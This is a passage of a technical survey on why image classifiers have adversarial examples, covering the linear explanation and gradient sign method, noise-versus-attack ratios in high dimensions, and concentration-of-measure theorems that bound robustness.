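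This ratio is smaller if the weights are unequal. The planned shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while the typical random shift is ε times their Euclidean norm. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or 310 for the largest image. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, because a random change to that value is as large as a planned one and has the right sign half the time. Such a classifier divides the cube into slabs, and a slab can be far from an image in the maximum norm. An attacker therefore gains a large advantage from planning only if the model spreads its weight over many values.

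Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A linear model responds to whatever matches its weights, even if the picture also contains much stronger patterns.

### The gradient sign method

Many neural networks are built from parts that compute weighted sums. A ReLU unit, for instance, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the output of a network of such units is a weighted sum of the image's values plus a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train.

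They therefore treated the loss J as a weighted sum in the neighbourhood of the image x, with the entries of the gradient as the weights. The perturbation that raises the loss most, if no value may change by more than ε, is then

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

where y is the correct label. To compute it, the attacker runs backpropagation once, keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and multiplies by ε. This is the fast gradient sign method.

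The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a gradient sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so each pixel value moved by about one level.

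The method is exact for logistic regression, because the score really is a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. With ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%, although the researchers saw no connection between the pattern of changes and 3s and 7s. This ε is a quarter of the pixel range, a much larger change than the one to the panda. They argue that it is justified because each pixel in these digits is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

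Deeper networks did little better than the linear model. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% on these mistakes. A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, measured on rescaled pixel values.

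This method uses only the gradient at the original image and takes a single step, so its success is evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit image along the gradient sign direction and recorded the network's scores as ε grew. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against the earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are scattered through the space like rational numbers among the reals. According to the linear explanation, they fill broad regions, and any perturbation that points partly along the gradient will reach one if it is large enough.

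The same explanation may also account for why perturbations made for one network cause errors in another. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation in the same direction should cause errors in all of them. The researchers tested this by giving digits altered for the maxout network to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. When the researchers attacked the RBF network directly, it misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%.

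Training a network on random noise does not make it resistant to adversarial changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with ε = 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 added to each. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of gradient sign examples, respectively. A network trained on gradient sign examples misclassified 17.9%. Random changes average out in the weighted sum, so the noisy training images hardly ever contain the kind of change that causes these errors.

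### How much longer random noise has to be

The ratio of √n compares how far two perturbations of equal size shift a score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a theorem on how much longer random noise must be than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. The theorem covers curved decision boundaries as well as flat ones.

If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the image, the smallest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and has length r. A perturbation in another direction must have length r/c to reach the boundary, where c is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the perpendicular. For a random direction in n dimensions, the size of c is typically about 1/√n, so the required length is typically about r√n. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and for these Fawzi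 and colleagues measure the distance backwards along the same line.

The cosine varies a lot between directions and is often smaller than 1/√n, so the median length is about 1.5r√n. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is roughly 575 times the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The theorem gives only loose bounds for a single random direction, from 0.31r√n to 33r√n when the parameter that controls its probability of failure is 0.05.

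Fawzi and colleagues also considered attackers who can choose the worst perturbation, but only from a random set of directions. Pick m random directions and allow any combination of them. Together they contain on average a fraction m/n of the perpendicular's squared length, so the best available direction has a cosine of about √(m/n), and the boundary is

$$r\sqrt{n/m}$$

away. The guarantee becomes much tighter as m grows. At m = 250, the lower and upper bounds are already close to this value. If m is a hundredth of n, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one, even though 99% of the dimensions are out of reach.

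Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this by hiding a message in a picture. They built the perturbation only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes, which left about one direction for every 228 dimensions. The combination they found made a network label the picture "pineapple", although the picture looked unchanged.

A curved boundary could be much closer or much farther in a random direction than a flat one. The theorem therefore needs a limit on curvature. Imagine the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The curvature κ is 1/R, where R is the radius of the smallest such ball over all points of the boundary and both sides. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. The condition is

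$$\kappa r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

where ζ is a number that is close to 1 if m is large, and much larger if m is 1.

The fraction m/n appears because a random movement travels a long way sideways, about r√(n/m) almost parallel to the boundary, while approaching it by only r. Over a sideways distance L, a surface with radius of curvature R bends by about L²/(2R), which here is r²n/(2Rm). This bend has to be small compared with r, so R/r must be large compared with n/m. If m is a hundredth of n, keeping the bend below a tenth of r requires R to be at least about 500 times r. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, R must be more than 750,000 times r.

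The researchers tested the formula on four networks: two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on CIFAR-10, and two larger networks for ImageNet photographs, VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation in the whole space and in a random subspace, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of n. They then divided the measured ratio of the two sizes by the predicted ratio, √(n/m). The average result was always between 1.00 and 1.10, so the formula was accurate to within about 10% on average. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the MNIST network at the smallest m and 0.06 for VGG-F.

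This is strong evidence for √(n/m) down to one direction in a hundred, but the experiment did not extend to purely random noise. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show a single photograph of a cauliflower, which VGG-F classifies as an artichoke after they add plainly visible random noise about 400 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. They also did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where three classes met.

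### Tests with large random noise

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested random noise on many more images. They used a gradient-based attack to find a small adversarial perturbation for each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. An image counted as sensitive to noise if even one of the 2,000 caused an error. For the three datasets of small images, they trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of classes and reported the median result. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes.

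| Test images | n | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

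The percentages for noise are based only on images on which the attack had succeeded. When the noise was twice as long as the adversarial perturbation, the networks misclassified almost no images, even in 2,000 attempts. Noise ten times as long as the perturbation left the ImageNet networks' classifications unchanged on more than 97% of images.

Sutton and colleagues prove that a flat boundary leads to this. Noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it only if the cosine of the angle between the noise and the perpendicular is above 0.1. This probability shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. It is about 1 in 70 million for a CIFAR-10 image and below 10⁻³²⁰ for an ImageNet one. Engineers therefore can't rely on random testing to find adversarial examples near a flat boundary, even if they can run many tests.

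A flat boundary explains why there is a large gap between random and adversarial perturbations, but it does not give reliable error rates for noise. At 1 in 70 million per attempt, 2,000 attempts would cause an error on about 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images, but the researchers observed errors on 40.6%. On ImageNet, a flat boundary would have produced no errors at all. Either the boundary often bends towards the image, or the attack missed shorter perturbations and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. For the clothing pictures, the same calculation predicts too many errors, on about 99% of images compared with the 57.4% observed.

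Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears. If typical images get closer to the boundary as n grows, the probability that random noise causes an error does not shrink. For a model to seem stable under random noise but still be vulnerable to attack, there must be some margin between the images and the boundary. Networks with good accuracy on noisy images have such a margin, and it can be wide enough to block random noise but narrow enough for a planned attack to cross.

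### The objection that the signal grows too

The √n ratio compares adversarial perturbations with random noise, so none of this shows that models with more inputs are easier to attack. The ratio could grow because random noise becomes less harmful, while the smallest adversarial perturbation stays just as visible.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) raises a problem with the linear argument. The perturbation shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n, but the score of the unperturbed image is a sum of n products, so it also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio of the shift to the original score stays constant, and the attacker gains nothing from the extra dimensions.

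They tested this by enlarging pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little random noise at both sizes. A linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary with a wide margin between the classes, misread 2.7% of the digits at both sizes. Making it misread 99% took a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or root-mean-square changes per pixel of 0.16 and 0.155. The perturbations were easy to see and looked equally strong at both sizes.

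Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of 100 by 100 images for which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the model gave weights near zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to mid-grey, a change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels. A person would also place that image halfway between the classes. This refutes the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

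Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, makes the same objection in terms of norms. The norms of the image and the weights both grow with n, so the score an attacker has to overcome changes too. But he goes too far when he states as a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. His proof assumes unbounded space, where a point can be any distance from the boundary. Images are confined to the cube, and the logistic regression model of Goodfellow and colleagues misread 99% of altered digits there. Dube also shows that the average distance to the edge of a region shrinks like 1/√n, but this holds for points spread evenly through the region, not for photographs.

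Whether dimension helps the attacker depends on how the unperturbed score grows with n. Suppose each value contributes, on average, cm to the score in favour of the correct label, for some fixed c. The score is then cmn, and the attacker succeeds if εmn is larger. The n cancels, leaving ε > c, so adding dimensions doesn't help. This happens in Tanay and Griffin's artificial images, where c is 0.5 over the half of each image that matters. But if some contributions favour the correct label and others count against it, they may largely cancel, as random signs do. The score then grows only like m√n, so the ε needed for an attack falls like 1/√n.

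The attack on the panda, with 150,528 values, needed a much smaller ε than the attack on the digits, with 784. This fits the second case, but GoogLeNet and the digit model also differ in almost everything else, including how they were trained and what they had to recognise. Tanay and Griffin argue that image size cannot account for the difference, because enlarging the digits did not make the attack any less visible. Their experiment is limited, however, because interpolated pixels repeat what the neighbouring pixels already contain, so every new pixel adds to the signal as reliably as the old ones.

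### How gradients grow with image size

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues defend a weaker version of the linear argument, in which vulnerability grows with √n instead of n. They correct Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that m, the average size of the weights, is independent of n.

Before training, engineers set a network's weights to random numbers, scaled to keep signals from growing or shrinking too much across layers. For a unit with n inputs, the weights' variance is proportional to 1/n, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√n. Substituting this for m in εmn gives a shift of about ε√n.

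This choice of weights also resolves the objection about the score, at least before training. Random weights are unrelated to the picture, so their products with the pixel values mostly cancel, and the score stays about the same size at any resolution. For example, if one unit's weights follow a bell curve with variance 1/n and the image consists of uniform random values, the score is typically about 0.58, while a planned perturbation shifts it by about 0.8ε√n. To offset the score, the attacker needs to change each value by about 6.6 grey levels at n = 784, but by only half a level at n = 150,528.

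Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this from one unit to whole networks. To first order, an attack with maximum norm ε raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon\left(\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}\right| + \dots + \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\right|\right)$$

which is the network's equivalent of εmn. They prove that, for ReLU networks with standard random weights, the sum in brackets grows like √n. The result covers both fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from the whole layer before, and convolutional ones, almost regardless of how many layers they have or how wide these are. It also holds for attacks limited by the Euclidean norm, provided that the limit grows with √n so that the change per pixel stays the same. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that each ReLU unit blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights. It does not cover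 residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and it applies only before training.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several different defences and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. Across all the networks, the average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how often the attack succeeded. Networks trained to have small gradients also resisted many-step attacks, with about the same loss of accuracy as networks trained on such attacks. This supports the view that the linear part of a network's behaviour accounts for much of its vulnerability to changes of this size.

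In further tests on enlarged copies of the same pictures, ordinary training did not remove the growth with √n, though strong training against attacks nearly did. The researchers blame the classifiers and not the images, since a picture with more pixels contains at least as much information about what it shows. They also found that as training continued, gradients shrank on the training images but rose on test images, and that this gap grew with √n. They suggest that away from its training examples, a network may return to something like its initial, random state.

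These results seem to conflict with those of Tanay and Griffin, whose linear model, a support vector machine, was no more vulnerable on enlarged digits. One possible reason is that training a support vector machine penalises large weights, which pushes any that do not help separate the classes towards zero. A network starts with random weights on every pixel, and ordinary training may leave much of that randomness in place. If so, higher dimension makes networks more vulnerable because of how people initialise and train them, and a different procedure could avoid the added vulnerability.

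### Networks with random weights

The linear argument also depends on networks being nearly linear over the distance that an attack covers. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces, and within each piece its output is exactly a weighted sum plus a constant. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) identified every piece along the straight line from an image to its gradient sign version. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

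That conclusion is too strong, because counting the pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them. The result does show that a network is not one weighted sum over the length of an attack. But the weights could change only slightly from each piece to the next, and the output would then still follow nearly a straight line, as the scores did when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along the gradient sign direction.

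*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that a network with random weights is very likely to be close to linear throughout a fairly large ball around the input, provided that it has a fixed number of layers and their widths do not differ too extremely. The gradient can still jump whenever a unit switches on or off, but it changes little enough that a single step along it is enough to find an adversarial example. This confirms the linear explanation for these networks, with the size of the change measured by Euclidean distance instead of the maximum norm.

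*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for most random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and that following the gradient in small enough steps finds them. Montanari and Wu later removed the conditions on width.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses a different argument, which does not require the network to be nearly linear. In a fully connected network with random first-layer weights and no added constants, rotating the input does not change the probability of each possible output, so no direction is special. If each unit's response also changes sign when its input does, opposite inputs receive opposite outputs, and the output is positive on half of the sphere of inputs with a given norm. On a high-dimensional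 sphere, almost every point lies close to any set that covers half of it, so the input is very likely to be close to a point where the output has the opposite sign.

The theorem gives a distance. For any τ, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), an input x has an adversarial example within

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{n-2}}\,\|x\|_2$$

unless the output at x is exactly zero. With τ = 10, the probability is at least 91%. At n = 150,528 the distance is then 2.6% of the input's norm. For an image of uniform random values this is 5.8 units, or a root-mean-square change of about four grey levels.

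The guarantee is weaker for convolutional networks because the n under the square root becomes the number of channels, the values recorded at each position in the input. A colour photograph has only three (red, green and blue), far too few for the theorem to guarantee a small perturbation. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, but it also needs many channels. Neither proof provides a way to find the perturbation.

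All these theorems are about networks whose weights are still random, so the labels they assign have no connection with what a picture shows. An adversarial example here is a nearby input that gets a different label from the original. Training changes the weights to fit the data, and the proofs don't cover that process, so they don't establish how vulnerable a trained network is. They do show that networks of these kinds are vulnerable before training, so training need not be the cause. Daniely mentions proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that adversarial examples exist in trained networks, but those proofs cover only networks with two layers.

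## Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable, and what they assume

The proofs about random networks depend on how engineers set the weights, but another group of theorems assumes almost nothing about the model. Each assumes a way the data might be distributed and shows that every classifier, or every one that makes some errors, has adversarial examples close to most inputs. If such a theorem applied to photographs, no new architecture or training method could solve the problem, so it matters whether its assumptions about the data are realistic.

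### Expanding half of a space

These theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies near any set of substantial volume. The simplest example is the surface of a ball of radius 1. Half of this surface consists of points whose first coordinate is zero or less. Adding every point within a distance ε = 0.1 of that half, measured along the surface, extends it to a first coordinate of sin(0.1) ≈ 0.0998 and leaves out only the cap beyond.

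This cap holds 45% of the surface in three dimensions, about 1.3% in 500 dimensions, and about 1 part in 70 million in 3,072 dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate of a random point is only about 0.018, so hardly any points reach the cap.

The half-sphere is the worst case. By a result called the isoperimetric inequality, no other set that covers half of the sphere grows less when expanded. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, combine this with a known bound on the size of the cap. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, whether in one piece or in scattered fragments, the share of the surface farther than ε from it is at most

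$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The cube of images has a similar property when distance is Euclidean. One half of the cube contains the darker images, whose values average less than 1/2. If the values in a 224 by 224 colour image are independent and uniform, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.00074. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly, can lower each value, and so the average, by about 0.0026, or 3.5 standard deviations, so all but about 0.03% of images are within a distance of 1 of the darker half. For other halves of the cube, the share of images farther away than this can be larger, but Shafahi and colleagues' bound limits it to 0.7%.

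The concentration function, α(ε), measures this. It is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set containing at least half of the space. If the data are spread unevenly, "share" means probability instead of volume. A space is concentrated if α(ε) is tiny even when ε is small compared with typical distances between points.

### Two concentric spheres

A good model's errors make up much less than half of the space. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, investigated how far away such a small set can be. Their artificial task had two classes, split equally between two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3. The dimension n was 500 in the main experiments. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly by checking whether a point is more than, say, 1.15 from the centre.

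The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new random points, ten million from each sphere. They then attacked the network by moving a point in small steps that raised the loss, rescaling it after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and still belonged to its original class. From random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

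Could a better network have kept its errors farther away? Gilmer and colleagues show that there is a limit that does not depend on the model. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from a random point, on average, if they form a single cap. If errors make up a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d to the nearest one is therefore at most about

$$d \approx \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

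Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a bell curve lies. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so at n = 500 the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. If the error rate stays at 1% and n rises to 150,528, the limit falls to 0.006.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks. The networks had three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and were trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. So on this task, any other classifier with the same error rate would have had errors about as close, or closer, which means the networks' adversarial examples were not due to errors in unusually bad places.

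One of the three designs, the quadratic network, shows how a model can be very accurate and still have adversarial examples. Its units square their inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

$$a_1z_1^2 + a_2z_2^2 + \dots + a_nz_n^2 = 1$$

where the z values are the point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The network is perfect if every coefficient a is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large and too small average out. An attacker can instead move the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

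The limit for spheres does not carry over directly to images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. The set was everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to a direction in which digits vary a lot. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. No actual model misclassifies exactly the constructed set, but the set proves that a 1% error rate on digits does not by itself force the errors to be as close as the network's were.

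### Any classifier with some error

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extend the argument from spheres to every concentrated space. Their proof needs only two expansions.

If the error rate is larger than α(b), more than half of all inputs must be within b of an error. Otherwise, at least half would be farther than b from every error, and expanding that half by b would cover all but at most a share α(b) of the space without reaching any error. The remaining share would be too small to contain all the errors. Since the inputs within b of an error make up more than half of the total, expanding that set by a further distance c leaves at most α(c) outside, so nearly every input lies within b + c of an error.

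The theorem covers bell-curve data, inputs spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, and inputs whose values are independent. For independent values, distance can be measured as the number of values an attacker changes, however large each change is. If a classifier has an error rate of 1% and each input has n = 150,528 values, a bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote implies that changing about 1,180 values is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. That number grows like √n, so its share of all the values, here 0.8%, shrinks like 1/√n.

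A proof that errors are nearby does not provide a quick way to find them. According to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), however, attackers can find them in time polynomial in the number of input values if those values are independent and the initial error rate isn't negligible.

Pixels in photographs are not independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several methods that estimate concentration from real datasets to work out how robust any classifier with a given error rate could be.

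### Classes spread over the cube

Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem that does not require the classifier to make errors on unaltered images. They assume instead that each class has a probability density on the cube [0,1]ⁿ with a maximum value, U. A class spread evenly over a region of volume V has U = 1/V, and U takes its lowest possible value, 1, when that region is the whole cube.

Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. With two or more labels, at most one class can fail this test. The other labels then cover at least half of the cube, and expanding their region by ε in the Euclidean norm leaves a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Only images in this remainder are safe. Since the density is never above U, the probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most U times the volume. So with a probability of at least

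$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

the classifier either mislabels the image already or mislabels another point within ε of it. The original theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a typographical error and correct from the proof.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. The bound is the same for any n, but a distance of 1 becomes less noticeable as n grows. At n = 150,528, random images are about 158 apart, and a perturbation of length 1 changes pixel values by a root-mean-square of two thirds of a grey level.

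But U = 1 is unrealistic, because a class that fills the whole cube evenly overlaps completely with every other class. A classifier that assigns this class at most half of the cube mislabels at least half of its images even without an attack. A better test divides the cube into two classes, images darker than mid-grey on average and images brighter. Each class then has U = 2, and a perfect classifier exists. By the bound, at least 98.6% of images still lie within a distance of 1 of the decision boundary.

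More classes do not weaken the guarantee much either. If 1,000 classes each fill their own thousandth of the cube, U is 1,000, and the bound is useless at ε = 1 but reaches 99.97% at ε = 2.

The theorem is much weaker for the maximum norm. If a slab fills half of the cube, expanding it by 8/255 in this norm still leaves 47% of the cube outside, whatever the dimension n. Shafahi and colleagues point out that such sets nearly match their bound, so a better proof could not improve it much. Attackers may still find adversarial examples for a particular model at the usual maximum-norm budgets, but this theorem does not guarantee that they exist.

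### Images from a smooth generator

A collection of photographs looks little like a uniform cube or a sphere, but a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi applies to more realistic pictures. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it, the theorem covers images made by a generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers from a bell curve into a picture. If the generator is smooth, so that a small change in the numbers causes only a small change in the picture, every classifier has adversarial examples.

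Suppose a classifier gives one label to half of the generated pictures and another label to the rest. Because the space of random numbers is concentrated, a change of length 2 in those numbers is enough to switch the label for about 95% of pictures. This is a short step, since two independent lists of 100 random numbers are typically about 14 apart. If the generator never changes a picture by more than L times the change in its numbers, the new picture is at most 2L from the original.

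The guarantee therefore depends on L. A generator that turns a cat into a dog over a very short interval has a large L, so a change of size 2L may be large and obvious. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could extend to real images, but only if someone finds a smooth generator that produces such images.

### What counts as an adversarial example in each proof

The theorems differ in which of the three definitions of an adversarial example they use.

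| Theorem | Data | The altered input's label must differ from | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two spheres | Its own true label | Any with errors |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Its own true label | Any with enough errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with limited density on the cube | The original's true label | Any, including perfect ones |
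| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Images from a smooth generator | The label the model gave the original | Any, including perfect ones |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe two of the theorems differently. Under Gilmer and colleagues' definition, a classifier that makes no errors on the spheres has no adversarial examples, and the quadratic network made none when it had unlimited training data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that these adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem compares the model's new label with the original image's true class, but they say it compares the new label with the model's label for the original. The difference doesn't affect the bound, because the two labels are the same for every correctly classified image and the theorem counts misclassified images separately.

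The choice of definition matters more for a perfect classifier. Under Shafahi and colleagues' definition, a perfect classifier has adversarial examples only where a small change alters what the picture shows, so its new label is correct. Engineers worry about a different case, in which the picture still shows a cat but the model no longer labels it as one. Applying the theorem to that case requires assuming that small perturbations do not change what a picture shows. If this is true of nearly all images, a perfect classifier would also be robust, and the theorem's assumptions cannot hold for those images.

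### How a high density empties the bound

The theorem for the cube allows U to be any finite number, but it guarantees nothing if U is too large. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the 224 by 224 colour images with no value above 254/255. These images fill about 10⁻²⁵⁷ of the cube, so U is about 10²⁵⁷. For a change of 8/255 to every value, the factor that multiplies U is about 10⁻²⁰⁴. The lower bound on the probability is then about 1 − 10⁵³, which is negative and so rules nothing out.

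More generally, suppose a class fills a region with volume e^(−λn), where λ is the rate at which the volume shrinks as n grows. Then U = e^(λn). Writing the perturbation's mean squared error as γ, so that ε² = nγ, gives

$$1 - \frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

As n grows, the bound approaches 1 if πγ is greater than λ and falls without limit if λ is greater. For a change of 8/255 to every value, πγ is 0.0031, so the guarantee fails in high dimensions if each added dimension reduces the class's share of the cube by more than about 0.3%.

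If a class lies exactly on a surface with fewer than n dimensions, it has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to every value, which makes U finite. But if the noise is at most 8/255 in either direction and the class varies in only a few dozen ways, U is still close to 16ⁿ. The bound is then informative only if the mean squared error is above 0.88, which is almost as large as the error between an all-black image and an all-white one.

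U can cancel the effect of dimension, as it does when pictures are enlarged. Shafahi and colleagues consider handwritten digits in which each pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels. They prove that if every classifier for the small digits has adversarial examples of length ε with some probability, then every classifier for the large digits has them at length bε with at least the same probability, and vice versa. The proof converts one task into the other by enlarging the pictures or averaging each block. The large digits have b² times as many values, so the root-mean-square change per pixel stays the same, and these extra pixels do not make the task fundamentally harder to solve robustly.

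In their experiments, networks with ordinary training were far more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. But networks trained on adversarial examples withstood perturbations about twice as large each time the image's side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. This supports Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' view that ordinary training causes the added vulnerability on enlarged images.

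Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but networks for CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable, whether or not they were trained on adversarial examples. Dimension cannot explain this difference, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class, which would give a lower U. But they did not measure U, and the classes may be closer together in CIFAR-10.

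### When a robust classifier can exist

An empty bound doesn't guarantee that attacks will succeed, but it also doesn't prove that any classifier can resist them. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, look for conditions under which a classifier can resist attacks.

They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. The term is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which has almost the opposite effect on robustness, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localized" instead.

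Pal and colleagues first prove that localization is necessary. Their data lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of the data even when an attacker can move each point by ε. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ must lie in a set with a volume of at most

$$C e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. A point is safe only if it is at least ε inside the region, and removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. In high dimensions, even a small margin of safety therefore forces nearly all members of the class into a tiny part of the region. If the classes are equally common, a similar condition applies to all of them.

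The classes must also be separated, because two localized classes could occupy the same tiny set. Suppose each class has a set containing at least 1 − δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members fall within 2ε of another class's set (γ here is a probability, not the mean squared error). Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks of size ε. It gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. The construction depends on separation and does not use the volumes.

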